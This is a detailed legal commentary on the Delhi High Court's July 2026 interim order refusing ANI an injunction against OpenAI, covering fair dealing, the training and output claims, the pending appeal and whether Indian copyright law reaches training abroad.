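# What the interim order in ANI v. OpenAI leaves undecided for Indian publishers and AI firms

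## What did the Delhi High Court decide on 24 July 2026?

In *ANI Media v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit in the Delhi High Court, the Indian news agency ANI accuses OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, of copying its articles to train the models behind the chatbot and reproducing them in its answers. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the court decides the suit. In his 135-page judgment, the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026) (the July order), he held provisionally that storing ANI's articles to train a language model is "fair dealing", a kind of use that India's Copyright Act, 1957 allows without the owner's permission. Three days later he corrected one paragraph, which had attributed a quotation from one American case to another, but left his findings unchanged. The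 findings do not bind the trial, and ANI has appealed, as Mishra (2026) reported in *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*.

### The parties and the suit

Asian News International (ANI) gathers news and sells it to other publishers and broadcasters, a business called syndication. It has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad, according to *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* (2026), a case note by the international law firm CMS. Subscribers may publish ANI's reports but not resell them, so its articles appear lawfully on many sites it does not control. ANI also earns advertising money from its own website and YouTube channel. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for free, sells subscriptions with extra features, and charges businesses and software developers for access to its models.

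The suit first came before Justice Bansal on 19 November 2024, when counsel told him that it was the first of its kind against OpenAI in India. According to the Delhi High Court's order of that day, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), ANI wanted OpenAI immediately to stop storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using ANI's works, and to cut off ChatGPT's access to those works wherever ANI or its subscribers had published them. OpenAI's counsel replied that the company had already put ANI's domain on a blocklist in October 2024, which would keep the site out of future training.

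Justice Bansal framed four questions. Does storing ANI's news to train ChatGPT infringe copyright? Does using it to generate answers infringe copyright? Does Section 52 of the Copyright Act, which lists permitted uses, protect OpenAI? Can Indian courts hear the case when the servers are in the United States? ANI also complained that ChatGPT invents news and names ANI as the source. None of the four questions covers that complaint, and the July order does not rule on it.

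Because the issues were new, the judge appointed two independent advisers to the court (*amici curiae*): Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising lawyer, and Arul George Scaria, a law professor. On the central question, Scaria thought that the fair-dealing provision could cover storage for training, and Ramanujan disagreed.

On 4 July 2025, Justice Bansal also allowed six outside organisations to argue points of law only. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry, which represents record producers, broadly supported ANI. Flux Labs AI, a start-up that builds on generative AI, and two think tanks, IGAP Project and the Broadband India Forum, supported OpenAI. The Delhi High Court lists 21 days of hearings between 21 February 2025 and 27 March 2026. On the last day, the judge reserved judgment, meaning he closed the argument to write his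 decision.

### Training, memorisation and retrieval

Much of the case depends on where in the system an article is at each stage. A large language model is a program that predicts the next word from the words before it. To build one, a developer first collects hundreds of billions of words of text, mostly copied from web pages by automated crawlers. Filters remove poor or harmful material. Software then splits the text into small pieces, called tokens, gives each a number, and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. During training, the model predicts hidden words in passages of text. Software compares each prediction with the original and adjusts the model slightly, and the predictions improve over many rounds. The developer then trains the model further on sample instructions and good responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing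 a text.

The finished model is a set of mathematical functions, so Ramanujan thought it implausible that ChatGPT keeps a full library of ANI's articles to draw on. Sometimes, though, a model can reproduce a passage from its training text word for word or nearly so, which is called memorisation. According to Ramanujan, this is more likely where a text contains unusual facts and the model has no general pattern to learn from. A model is also more likely to repeat a passage that appears many times in its training text. ANI stressed this point because its business is to have the same report appear on many websites.

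When a user asks about something recent, ChatGPT can also search the web, fetch a page, and base its answer on that page, even if the article was never in its training data. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An answer that closely follows a news report may therefore come from memorisation or from a page the system has just fetched, and readers often cannot tell which from the answer alone.

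This is why there are two claims. The training claim is about the copies that OpenAI made and stored before any user typed a question, and it could succeed even if ChatGPT never repeated a sentence of ANI's. The output claim is about ChatGPT's answers, and it could succeed over an article that OpenAI never used for training.

### Did ANI have a case on first view?

An Indian court deciding whether to grant an interim injunction considers three things: whether the applicant has a prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound before the evidence is tested at trial; which side would suffer more if the interim decision later proved wrong (the "balance of convenience"); and whether the applicant, without the order, would suffer harm that money could not repair. Justice Bansal added a fourth factor, the public interest, which he said carries particular weight in intellectual-property cases. ANI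 failed on all four, though the court accepted more of its argument on the prima facie case than the result suggests.

ANI won first on ownership and storage. The judge accepted for now that ANI owns the copyright in the articles on its website and did not give it up by putting them online for free. Under Section 14 of the Act, only the owner may reproduce a literary work, and since 1994 the section has expressly included storing the work "in any medium by electronic means". OpenAI answered that its copies were only an intermediate step, from which the model extracts grammar, syntax and patterns of language. Flux Labs and Scaria argued that storage without further reproduction should not count. Justice Bansal reasoned that the section's wording does not distinguish between temporary and permanent storage and that the purpose of a copy does not matter at this stage, so storing the articles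 was reproduction even if OpenAI deleted them after training.

That would have been infringement, but Section 14 makes the owner's rights subject to the rest of the Act, including Section 52. OpenAI relied on Section 52(1)(a)(i), which permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". Justice Bansal first asked whether training has one of those purposes. ANI objected that a company selling subscriptions cannot call its business private use or research. He replied that Parliament had limited several neighbouring clauses to non-commercial use, but not this one. He also held that "private" can describe a company's closed operations, and that OpenAI gives no outsider access to its training data. Courts, he added, should read "research" in the light of present technology, to include machine learning. He then asked whether the dealing was fair. He found no uniform test in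 the Indian cases, so he framed three questions for this one. The first was whether OpenAI used the articles only for training, and nobody had shown him any other use. The second was whether that use competes with ANI or damages its legitimate interests. He thought ChatGPT's many functions quite distinct from a news agency's, and ANI had produced no evidence of lost market share or subscription revenue. The third was whether ChatGPT's functions serve the public interest, and he found that they do because they help with education, scientific research, translation and access for people with disabilities.

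In *Llama in India*, on his blog TechnoLlama, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz writes that he knows of no earlier court that has treated AI training as private use. The finding is open to dispute. Ramanujan's main objection before the judge was that even if the training process is private, its purpose is to make a product that answers the public. Justice Bansal replied that research is normally done in private and only its results are made public, as when an academic reads in private and then publishes a book. That comparison helps OpenAI only as long as its outputs do not contain ANI's own text, so this finding depends on the one about outputs.

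The facts behind the ruling are also thin. ANI had not identified any of its own articles in OpenAI's training data, and Justice Bansal saw no factual basis in its pleading for finding that training infringed its copyright. He still considered fair dealing because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily. According to *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a commentary by the Indian intellectual-property practice Intepat, the analysis rests on that admission, not on proof of what the training data contained.

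On outputs, ANI offered nine examples of answers that it said copied its reports. These did not show that the models had memorised the reports, because the articles that the judge listed were published in August or September 2024, after the models' training had ended (April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o). He inferred that ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles from the web. ANI had not pleaded that retrieval is itself an infringement, so he did not decide that general question and instead compared the answers ANI had offered with its articles.

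Copyright protects the wording of a news report but not its facts. Justice Bansal followed the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *R.G. Anand v. Deluxe Films* and compared the works as wholes. In oral argument ANI had pressed only one example, an interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra after he won silver at the 2024 Olympics. When asked what she had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, ChatGPT gave the gist in different words and added its own commentary. ANI then asked it to say "exactly" what she said, and it produced part of a quotation with an explanation. The judge called this second request an adversarial prompt, one designed to force protected text out of a model. That seems harsh, since a reader who wanted the quotation might ask for it in much the same way. But the label matters little, because he also held, provisionally, that the speaker, not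 ANI, owned the copyright in the quoted words, and the answer left out the rest of a much longer article.

The judge looked at one more example, in which ChatGPT had listed four recent ANI stories on request, and found its wording substantially different from ANI's headlines. He did not examine the other seven examples. ANI's counsel had not addressed them in argument and had not answered a note in which OpenAI denied any substantial similarity. His finding that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles is therefore based on a close look at two of the nine examples.

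Justice Bansal first found that the court could hear the case. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue where it carries on business, and ANI has its registered office and principal place of business within the court's territory. OpenAI also offers its services there, and ANI obtained the disputed answers there. He also provisionally rejected OpenAI's argument that the Act cannot apply to training on American servers.

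### Convenience, harm and the public interest

The lack of a prima facie case was enough for ANI to lose. Justice Bansal still considered the other parts of the test, treating the balance of convenience and irreparable harm together.

ANI said that ChatGPT's quotations and summaries keep readers away from its website, which reduces its advertising income. It also complained that OpenAI pays comparable news organisations for their material but had chosen not to pay ANI. The judge found nothing in the pleading or the documents to show that ANI had lost subscribers or syndication income. He noted that website owners can block crawlers and that ANI had not done so. OpenAI said it had blocked ANI's site itself, both for training and for ChatGPT's search function. ANI pointed out that OpenAI could still collect the same articles from subscribers' sites. The judge replied that those subscribers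 could also block OpenAI, and might have commercial reasons for not doing so. This answer is weaker than the others because it makes the protection of ANI's copyright depend on what suits its subscribers.

ANI had offered OpenAI a licence at a stated price, which persuaded the judge that damages could compensate ANI for any loss if it won at trial. An injunction, by contrast, could significantly affect OpenAI's functioning in ways that money might not repair.

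In his view, the public interest also weighed against an injunction. It would harm the growth of AI, particularly the language models that Indian developers are building, and would affect millions of ChatGPT users in India, many of whom pay nothing. He added, without giving figures, that developing a model would be economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. The two *amici* disagreed less about the injunction than about the law. Ramanujan, who believed that storage for training infringes copyright, also warned that a blanket order would hurt ordinary users, and he thought money could compensate ANI.

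These are large consequences for an order about one news agency's articles. OpenAI said it had already stopped taking material from ANI's website, so an order to keep it that way would have changed little for either company. The rest of ANI's request was more burdensome. OpenAI said that deleting the works it had stored would give ANI the final relief before trial and conflict with OpenAI's duty under American law to preserve training data. Blocking ChatGPT from using ANI's reports on every subscriber's website would have gone well beyond the one domain that OpenAI had blocked. Justice Bansal did not weigh these parts separately and dismissed the whole application.

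## How binding is the order, and what could the appeal change?

Justice Bansal wrote at the end of the Delhi High Court's July order that his observations served only to decide ANI's application and would have "no bearing on the final outcome of the suit". Indian judges routinely end interim rulings this way, but the statement matters in practice because the judge who tries the case can hear the evidence and still hold that training on ANI's articles infringes copyright, without having to overrule anything.

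### Whom the order binds

The order refuses an injunction, so it requires nobody to do anything and its direct effect is modest. OpenAI may carry on, and ANI must win its appeal or wait for the trial. ANI can apply again only if the facts change, for instance if it finds its own reports in OpenAI's training data. Other publishers can still sue and seek their own injunctions. They include the members of the Digital News Publishers Association, such as The Times Group, India Today Group and The Hindu, according to Jha in *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*. The association has not brought its own claim.

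When an Indian High Court finally decides a point of law, the lower courts in its territory must follow the ruling, and other judges of the same court ordinarily follow it or refer the question to a larger bench. But in *State of Assam v. Barak Upatyaka D.U. Karmachari Sanstha* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an interim order that does not finally decide an issue cannot be a precedent, and that the reasons given for it are only tentative. The employees in that case had relied on interim directions that the Supreme Court itself had given in another dispute, so the rule applies regardless of the court's seniority. A judge in Mumbai or Chennai should therefore read the July order carefully but need not follow it, and even a district judge in Delhi may treat its account of Section 52 as provisional.

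### Why it may be influential anyway

In practice, much of Indian intellectual-property law is "interim-order jurisprudence", writes the Delhi advocate Kaushik in *Is training an AI model 'public interest'?* He tells of a senior colleague who planned to leave rulings on interim applications out of a commentary on patent law, but put them back because too little law remained without them. Kaushik expects the July order to have great influence for the same reason. Bhalla and Singhal, in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, also think it may become a foundation for how Indian judges approach disputes over training.

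Some of the cases discussed in the July order support Kaushik's view. Justice Bansal describes one of the fair-dealing authorities, *India TV v. Yashraj Films*, as a ruling on an interim injunction. *Rupendra Kashyap v. Jiwan Publishing House*, the Delhi decision on which ANI relied most for its argument about commercial use, seems to have been an interim ruling too, since the passage he quotes refers to the defendants' "reply to the application". ANI still cited *Jiwan*, and the judge distinguished it rather than dismissing it as interim. AI companies will presumably cite the July order in the same way, and their opponents will have to answer it.

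In *Bajaj Auto v. TVS Motor Company* (2009), a patent dispute over a motorcycle engine, the Supreme Court complained that suits over patents, trademarks and copyright stay pending for years while the parties fight mainly about the temporary injunction. It said courts should hear such suits day by day and normally give final judgment within four months of filing. In ANI's case, the decision on the interim application alone came 20 months after the first hearing. Kaushik thinks that little has changed since 2009 and that the trial may never take place. If the parties settle, the July order and any appeal ruling on it could remain the main Indian discussion of AI training for some time.

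### The appeal so far

ANI has appealed the order to a Division Bench, the two High Court judges who hear appeals from a single judge. Jha reported the appeal on 7 September 2026, the day before its first scheduled hearing. That hearing did not take place because the bench did not assemble. Mishra noted in *Delhi HC to hear ANI's copyright appeal against OpenAI on September 14* that the bench's senior judge, V. Kameswar Rao, had been appointed Chief Justice of the Patna High Court.

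On 15 September Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora took up the appeal and issued notice to OpenAI, which is a formal call for a reply and implies no view of the merits. ANI's counsel, Sidhant Kumar, said OpenAI had volunteered not to download or scrape content from ANI's website from 11 September 2024 until the July order, according to Mint's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI’s reply on ANI plea to stop ChatGPT*. He asked the bench to keep that arrangement in place. The judges declined to make any order without hearing OpenAI, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content*.

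The terms of the arrangement are unclear. Kumar's starting date is two months before the suit first came to court, while OpenAI's counsel had said that ANI's domain was blocked in October 2024. Kumar's request suggests that ANI no longer considers OpenAI bound by whatever it promised.

Kapil Sibal, who had appeared for the Broadband India Forum before Justice Bansal, asked the bench to hear an intervenor as well, arguing that the case has global implications. If the judges agree, the appeal could grow closer to the size of the original hearing. They set the next hearing for 5 December 2026. Under the Commercial Courts Act, which governs the suit, appeal courts should try to finish within six months of filing. That would be early March 2027, but the Act sets no penalty for missing the target.

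### Fair dealing, fair use and the other grounds

ANI's main ground, as Mishra reported it, is that India has fair dealing, not fair use. The American fair use statute introduces its list of purposes with "such as", so a court may add to the list. The court then weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The list in India's Section 52(1)(a) is closed, so a defendant whose purpose is not on it loses, however harmless the copying. ANI says that commercial exploitation at scale is not on the list, and that Justice Bansal widened "private or personal use, including research" beyond what Parliament wrote.

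Justice Bansal accepted the premise. He corrected his own question of November 2024, in which he had used the term "fair use", and he tested OpenAI's purpose before turning to fairness. He also recorded that counsel broadly agreed that the American four-factor test does not apply in India. ANI has a stronger argument against his use of American decisions. He quoted or described three fair-use decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, to support his finding that training does not replace ANI's articles in the market. In the *Rameshwari Photocopy* case, about course packs at Delhi University, a Division Bench had held that American decisions applying the four factors have no persuasive value in India.

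*Rameshwari* can be distinguished because it concerned a different clause, on copying for teaching, to which the word "fair" does not apply. In *B.D. Bhandari*, a case about study guides to textbooks, another Division Bench had borrowed the American idea that a "transformative" use, one with a substantially different purpose, does not infringe. But Justice Bansal used *Bhandari* selectively. ANI had cited a sentence from it saying that commercial exploitation takes a use outside "fair use", and he set that aside because it concerned the teaching clause, whose scope is "entirely different". A few pages later he saw no reason not to use *Bhandari*'s reasoning on transformative works as a guide to the clause OpenAI relies on, although the Division Bench had also developed that test under the teaching clause before extending it to reviews.

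The words "at scale" point to another gap, because none of his own three questions covers how much of each article OpenAI copied. Two of the Indian decisions he surveyed, one from Madras and one from Delhi, treated the amount taken as relevant to fairness. He could have said that the amount matters little when the use is transformative, as the first judge in the study-guide litigation did. An appeal court might still want the point addressed, since training ordinarily uses whole articles.

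Two of ANI's other grounds concern what OpenAI has said and done elsewhere. As Srivastava reports in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, ANI points out that OpenAI pays the Financial Times and other publishers for news to train on and distribute. ANI asks why OpenAI needs those licences if training is fair dealing. The July order does not directly address this. Justice Bansal looked for lost market share and lost subscriptions and did not count a lost licence fee as harm. A defender of the order could say that counting it would be circular, because ANI loses a fee only if the law required OpenAI to pay one. The existing licence deals weaken that argument but do not defeat it, since a company may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit or to get material it could not otherwise reach.

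ANI also argues that an injunction could hardly harm the development of AI, because OpenAI described ANI's content as a minuscule fraction of its training data. This is a good point against the order as Justice Bansal wrote it, since he gave no reason to think that losing one agency's reports would set any developer back. He was concerned about the cumulative effect, because if ANI can demand a licence, so can everyone else. That is a fair worry about a final ruling, but it is less persuasive about a temporary order between two companies, which would have no force as precedent.

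The remaining grounds look weaker. ANI argues that public availability gives OpenAI no right to copy, but the judge had already accepted that ANI kept its copyright when it published for free. In discussing the public interest, he did write loosely that AI models need information "in public domain", a phrase that copyright lawyers use only for works nobody owns. ANI also says that he gave too little weight to OpenAI's alleged admission that it scraped, stored and commercially exploited the articles, according to Hindustan Times' *ANI moves Delhi high court division bench in OpenAI case*. Yet he relied on the admission of storage to find that OpenAI had reproduced ANI's work, and he assumed that its purpose was commercial. ANI adds that OpenAI infringed its rights to adapt and translate the articles, but those rights are also subject to Section 52, so relying on them does not avoid the fair-dealing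 finding.

### The argument over "private"

Most of the appeal on the training claim concerns the meaning of a few words in Section 52(1)(a)(i). Two Indian lawyers, from Nishith Desai Associates and Resolüt Partners, set out the case against the order's interpretation of them in a column for Mint on 31 July. Private use, they write, has traditionally meant use by individuals for their own purposes, and research has meant academic or other non-commercial inquiry. The order extends both to large-scale commercial training of AI models.

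In 1957 the clause protected "research or private study". Parliament changed this to "private use, including research" in 1994 and to "private or personal use, including research" in 2012. Ramanujan, one of the two advisers to the court, argued that words take meaning from their neighbours, so "private" and "personal" both refer to a human being. Justice Bansal disagreed because dictionaries apply "private" to groups and companies as well as individuals. He also reasoned that if the two words meant the same thing, "private" would be redundant, whereas the amendments show that Parliament steadily widened the clause.

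Justice Bansal's second ground can also be used against his reading. If "private" covers individuals, closed groups and companies, then it already covers everything that "personal" covers, which makes "personal" redundant. A court could avoid this by giving "personal" a separate meaning, perhaps an individual's use outside a private setting, but he did not suggest one. The dictionary evidence is also less helpful than it looks, because "private" has more than one sense. A private company is private because the state does not own it, while a private room is private because outsiders cannot enter. Justice Bansal began with the first sense but decided the point on the second, reasoning that OpenAI keeps its training data in a closed space. Many commercial copies would meet that test, including photocopies of a competitor's manual that a manufacturer keeps for internal use.

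The history does not clearly favour him. According to the official notes on the 1994 amendment, which he quoted, a narrow reading of "private study" might lead to "harassment to public". That is a reason to protect ordinary people who copy things for themselves, but it doesn't settle whether to protect a company assembling hundreds of billions of words.

He also relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *B. Malini Mallya*, about a ballet performed at an institute in New Delhi. He read it as holding that the performance was "private use" and so within the clause. But in the passage he quoted, the Supreme Court wrote only that the injunction in that case would not apply to a performance if it fell within the clause. It did not find that any performance had done so. His reading may be the easiest point for ANI to attack in this part of the order, because an appeal court can check it by reading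 three paragraphs.

### Research for profit

The order is stronger on the commercial point. Justice Bansal pointed to neighbouring clauses that Parliament expressly limited to non-commercial use, and gave examples from Section 52(1)(a) itself. A paid book reviewer can still rely on the exception for criticism, as can a news agency that sells its reports on the exception for current events. ANI is such an agency, so it is badly placed to argue that profit alone defeats fair dealing.

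The column in Mint cites *Rupendra Kashyap v. Jiwan Publishing House* against this, reading it as a decision that the clause is unavailable where the use amounts to commercial exploitation. The ruling, as quoted, is narrower. The defendants printed and sold past examination papers without a licence and argued that students would use them for research or study. The court replied that the exception belongs to the person doing the research, and that a publisher cannot rely on its customers' research. Justice Bansal thought OpenAI's position different because it does the research itself and does not give ANI's articles to anyone. He distinguished *TIPS Industries v. Wynk Music*, a Bombay decision about a streaming service, in the same way, because the service was supplying songs to its users and tried to rely on their private listening as a defence.

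That distinction seems right but incomplete. ANI's best response is that OpenAI sells access to a product made from the articles, and that the public gets the value of the research through that product. Whether this makes OpenAI more like a scholar or the examination-paper publisher depends on how much of the original articles remains in what customers receive, which is a question of evidence.

Justice Bansal relied on the Supreme Court of Canada's *CCH Canadian* decision, which held that lawyers who look up cases for paying clients are doing research, to show that research can be commercial. He described the Canadian provision as equivalent to India's, but the wording differs. Canada lists research separately from private study, much as India did in 1957. Since 1994 the Indian clause has treated research as part of private use. The Canadian court could therefore say that research need not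 be private, but an Indian court cannot easily say the same. *CCH* helps OpenAI argue that research can be done for profit, but OpenAI still has to show that its use was private.

Comparisons with other countries give each side only limited support. According to the Mint column, the European Union limits private copying to non-commercial use by natural persons, Britain limits its research exception to non-commercial research, and Australia refers to "private and domestic use". Justice Bansal's reading would therefore make India unusual. But the British rule also supports that reading a little, because Britain's statute expressly excludes commercial research, while India's Parliament added no such exclusion when it amended this clause in 2012.

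Justice Bansal also considered whether training a machine counts as research. He started from dictionary definitions of research, such as careful study or investigation. He then applied the doctrine of updating construction, under which courts read an old statute in the light of new technology. He relied on a Supreme Court decision that allowed a typewriter expert to testify under the Evidence Act of 1872, which mentions handwriting and science but not typewriters. He also imagined a robot teacher, and thought it would be regressive to deny it the exception that lets human teachers copy works in class.

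The typewriter case is a fair example of the doctrine, but a comparatively easy one, because admitting a new kind of expert took nothing from anyone. A wider research exception reduces what copyright owners can charge for. The lawyers in Mint point out that Singapore enacted a specific exception for computational data analysis, and that the European Union enacted exceptions for text and data mining. Both legislated instead of leaving their courts to stretch an older rule. This gives an appeal court a respectable reason to say that the choice belongs to Parliament, though it does not prove that the Indian clause cannot cover training, and Scaria, the other adviser, thought that it could.

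### How far the Division Bench may go

An appeal court can overturn an interim order only on limited grounds. The leading authority is *Wander v. Antox* (1990), a trademark dispute whose history resembles ANI's position. A single judge refused a temporary injunction, a Division Bench granted it, and the Supreme Court restored the refusal. The Supreme Court held that an appeal court should not replace the first judge's discretion with its own unless the judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored settled principles on interim injunctions. If the first judge's conclusion was reasonably possible on the material, the appeal court should not interfere, even if it would have decided differently. The Supreme Court applied the rule in another trademark case, *Shyam Sel and Power v. Shyam Steel Industries* (2022), and restated it in *Ramakant Ambalal Choksi v. Harish Ambalal Choksi*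 (2024), a property dispute.

The rule protects the July order most where Justice Bansal exercised discretion, as he did on convenience, irreparable harm and the public interest. His finding on fairness, which he called a question of fact, degree and overall impression, was also largely discretionary. ANI will also find it hard to say that he ignored a settled test of fairness, because Indian courts have never settled on one. The rule gives less protection to his reading of "private", because the meaning of a statute is a question of law and a judge has no discretion to misread it. OpenAI will presumably answer that the judge needed only a tenable reading at the interim stage, and that the correct one should be decided at trial. How the Division Bench treats that answer may matter more than its view of how dictionaries define "private".

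### What each outcome would leave behind

If the Division Bench affirms the order, its reasons will matter more than the result. If it said only that Justice Bansal's view was open to him, his reading of Section 52 would remain one judge's provisional opinion. If it went further and agreed that training is private use and research, that finding would still be provisional under the Supreme Court's rule on interim orders, but single judges in Delhi, one of whom will presumably try ANI's suit, would be slow to depart from it.

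A reversal on Section 52 would not automatically give ANI its injunction. Justice Bansal also refused it on the balance of convenience and irreparable harm, and ANI must get those findings overturned too. That will be hard, given that ANI itself offered a licence at a stated price. The Division Bench could therefore hold that the exception probably does not cover training and still refuse to restrain OpenAI. Losing that way might help ANI, and other publishers negotiating with AI companies, more than a narrow victory would. The bench could also send the application back to a single judge to reconsider on a corrected view of the law.

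The appeal judges may prefer to decide as little as possible. Since the lack of irreparable harm is enough to refuse an injunction, they could dismiss the appeal on that ground without addressing fair dealing. They could point to ANI's thin pleading on the training claim. They could also record a fresh promise by OpenAI to stay off ANI's website and send the parties to trial. According to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026), OpenAI disputed in its 21 November filing that Indian law applies to training abroad. The judges could also use that argument to dispose of the training claim without interpreting "research".

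*Bajaj* suggests a middle course. In that case, the Supreme Court let TVS keep selling its motorcycle, ordered it to keep accounts of its sales, and told the trial court to decide the suit within about ten weeks. A similar order here could require OpenAI to preserve records of its use of ANI's articles while the trial proceeded quickly. This would protect a later award of damages without affecting ChatGPT's users. Ten weeks would be optimistic for a case with this much technical evidence, but a firm timetable would address the Supreme Court's complaint better than another long argument about the injunction.

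### A further step to the Supreme Court

Neither company has a right to a second appeal from the Division Bench, but the loser could ask the Supreme Court for special leave under Article 136 of the Constitution, which the court may grant or refuse at its discretion. The main points in favour of leave are the general importance of the question and its effect on an industry that the government wants to build up. The interim stage of the case counts against leave, because the court may well prefer to wait for a judgment based on tested evidence. It could also use the petition mainly to speed up the trial, as it did in *Bajaj*.

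If the Supreme Court took the case and interpreted Section 52(1)(a)(i), Article 141 would make its interpretation binding on every court in India. It could also decide the injunction alone and expressly leave the legal question open. Under *Kunhayammed v. State of Kerala* (2000), if the Supreme Court refuses leave without giving reasons, it does not adopt the High Court's reasoning. The Division Bench's ruling would then remain in force between ANI and OpenAI, and a publisher with a better-documented claim could raise the same question again.

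## Does Indian copyright law reach training done on servers abroad?

OpenAI needs an exception in India's Copyright Act only if the Act applies to its training. The company trains its models on servers in the United States, and on 21 November 2026 it asked the Delhi High Court to rule that the Act does not cover what it does there. If the judges agree, ANI's training claim fails, however they interpret the exception for "private or personal use, including research".

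### Hearing the case and applying the Act

According to Reuters' *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026), the case concerns whether publishers can sue in the countries where people use chatbots, or only where companies build and train the models. That description combines two legal issues, a court's jurisdiction and the reach of its country's statute. A court may have jurisdiction over a foreign company and still find that its own country's statute does not cover what the company did, and it may even apply another country's law. In *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an English court could decide whether a man in England had infringed American copyright. Because ANI bases its training claim on the Indian Act, it has to show both that the Delhi court can hear the claim and that the Act applies to the copying.

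The easier question was whether the court could hear the case. ANI could sue in Delhi under Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act because its head office is there, a fact OpenAI did not dispute. Justice Bansal thought ANI also met the ordinary rule in Section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, under which a plaintiff can sue where the defendant lives or does business, or where at least part of the dispute arose.

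OpenAI disputed the court's jurisdiction from the start, arguing in January 2025 that it had no physical presence or servers in India, according to Scroll.in's *Indian courts have no jurisdiction in ANI copyright case*. It later argued that ANI had joined two separate causes of action and had to establish jurisdiction for each. It also cited ChatGPT's terms of use, which require disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts. ANI replied that infringement does not depend on any contract with users. Justice Bansal did not rule on the terms of use, but ANI seems right. It presumably accepted the terms when it entered its test questions, but it is suing as a copyright owner, which it could do without an account.

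Both *amici* thought the court could hear the case, and in its latest filing, as Business Today describes it, OpenAI challenges only the finding that Indian copyright law applies. Having an office in Delhi doesn't help ANI on that question, because section 62(2) determines which court an owner may use, not where the copying must happen for the Act to cover it.

### From ANI's website to an American server

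Justice Bansal agreed with OpenAI that the Act has no force outside India. But in the Delhi High Court's July order, he wrote that storing the articles on American servers was only the "terminal step" in a chain of events that begins when OpenAI accesses the works from India and transmits them abroad. He saw nothing in the Act that required him to examine that step alone. If it did, he thought, infringers could evade Indian law by moving the step to a foreign server. Ramanujan had argued much the same. Scaria sided with OpenAI, arguing that if the entire training process takes place abroad, accessing data from India does not bring it under the Act.

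This reasoning is open to challenge because the Act clearly reserves only the last link to the copyright owner. Under Section 13, copyright subsists "throughout India", and Section 14 lists what only the owner may do, such as reproducing or translating a work. Accessing a work is not on the list. On the training claim itself, Justice Bansal found that storing the articles was the act of reproduction, and OpenAI stored them in America. OpenAI likewise argued in its November filing that merely accessing content does not breach copyright. "The training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India," the company wrote.

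The judge's worry about evasion is real, but legislatures have addressed similar worries explicitly in legislation. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 applies to data processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its recitals extend this duty to models trained elsewhere. India's Copyright Act has no comparable provision, and an appeal court could reasonably leave Parliament to add one.

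ANI told Reuters that Indian law applies because OpenAI begins the training process by taking articles from ANI's website in India. (Reuters owns 26% of ANI but says it is not involved in its operations.) This argument would be much stronger if ANI could show that OpenAI made a copy in India, even briefly, because Justice Bansal held that temporary storage counts as reproduction. A web page downloads to the machine that requests it, so the location of OpenAI's crawlers matters, but the judge made no finding on where they are.

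The judge also did not say where ANI's website is hosted. Many sites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world to load faster, so a crawler in Virginia may never contact a machine in India. OpenAI could also have taken some articles from Common Crawl, an American archive of web pages that the judge mentioned as a usual source of training text. An explainer in Mint (2026) points out that AI companies often collect material in many countries and spread their computers across several more. If the appeal judges reject the idea of a chain, ANI will need evidence at trial of how and where OpenAI obtained the articles.

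### The two Delhi precedents

Justice Bansal relied on two earlier decisions of his court, *Blueberry Books v. Google India* (2016) and *Neetu Singh v. Telegram* (2022). Scaria had cited both to show that the court could hear the suit, but they give less support to the conclusion that the Act applies to training abroad.

In *Blueberry Books*, Amazon, one of the defendants, said that any infringement had happened only in the United States. It relied on download restrictions and said there had been only 33 downloads, for a small sum. The Division Bench did not hold that the Indian Act covers acts in America. It refused to accept Amazon's account at an early stage because the facts were in dispute and came from one side's pleadings, whereas in ANI's case nobody disputes where OpenAI trained its models.

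*Neetu Singh* concerned course materials that people were sharing on the messaging service Telegram. The judge held that Telegram could not leave the owners without a remedy in India by keeping its servers in Singapore. Justice Bansal thought this reasoning "fully applicable", though he acknowledged that the materials were circulating in India. That is an important difference, as OpenAI had argued. Telegram's users in India were receiving the copied materials, so there was infringement in India wherever the company kept the files, whereas OpenAI's training data does not circulate in India. ANI might also have a remedy in the United States, though if it sued there it would face the fair use defence and American legal costs.

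### Are training and answers one act?

Justice Bansal's further reason for applying the Act was that ChatGPT's answers depend on the training and reach users in India, so he would not entirely separate the scraping and training from the output claim. Guadamuz, writing on TechnoLlama, calls the territorial ruling the only part of the order he finds dubious. He thinks there are good reasons to treat training and outputs as separate acts, and that merging them defeats the purpose of limiting a statute to the country that enacted it.

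The judge's findings support this objection. He thought that ChatGPT had probably fetched the articles in ANI's examples from the web, so the answers before the court did not come from the training copies. A trained model did write those answers, but a trained model writes everything ChatGPT produces. If that were enough to bring OpenAI's training under Indian law, an answer on any subject would do so.

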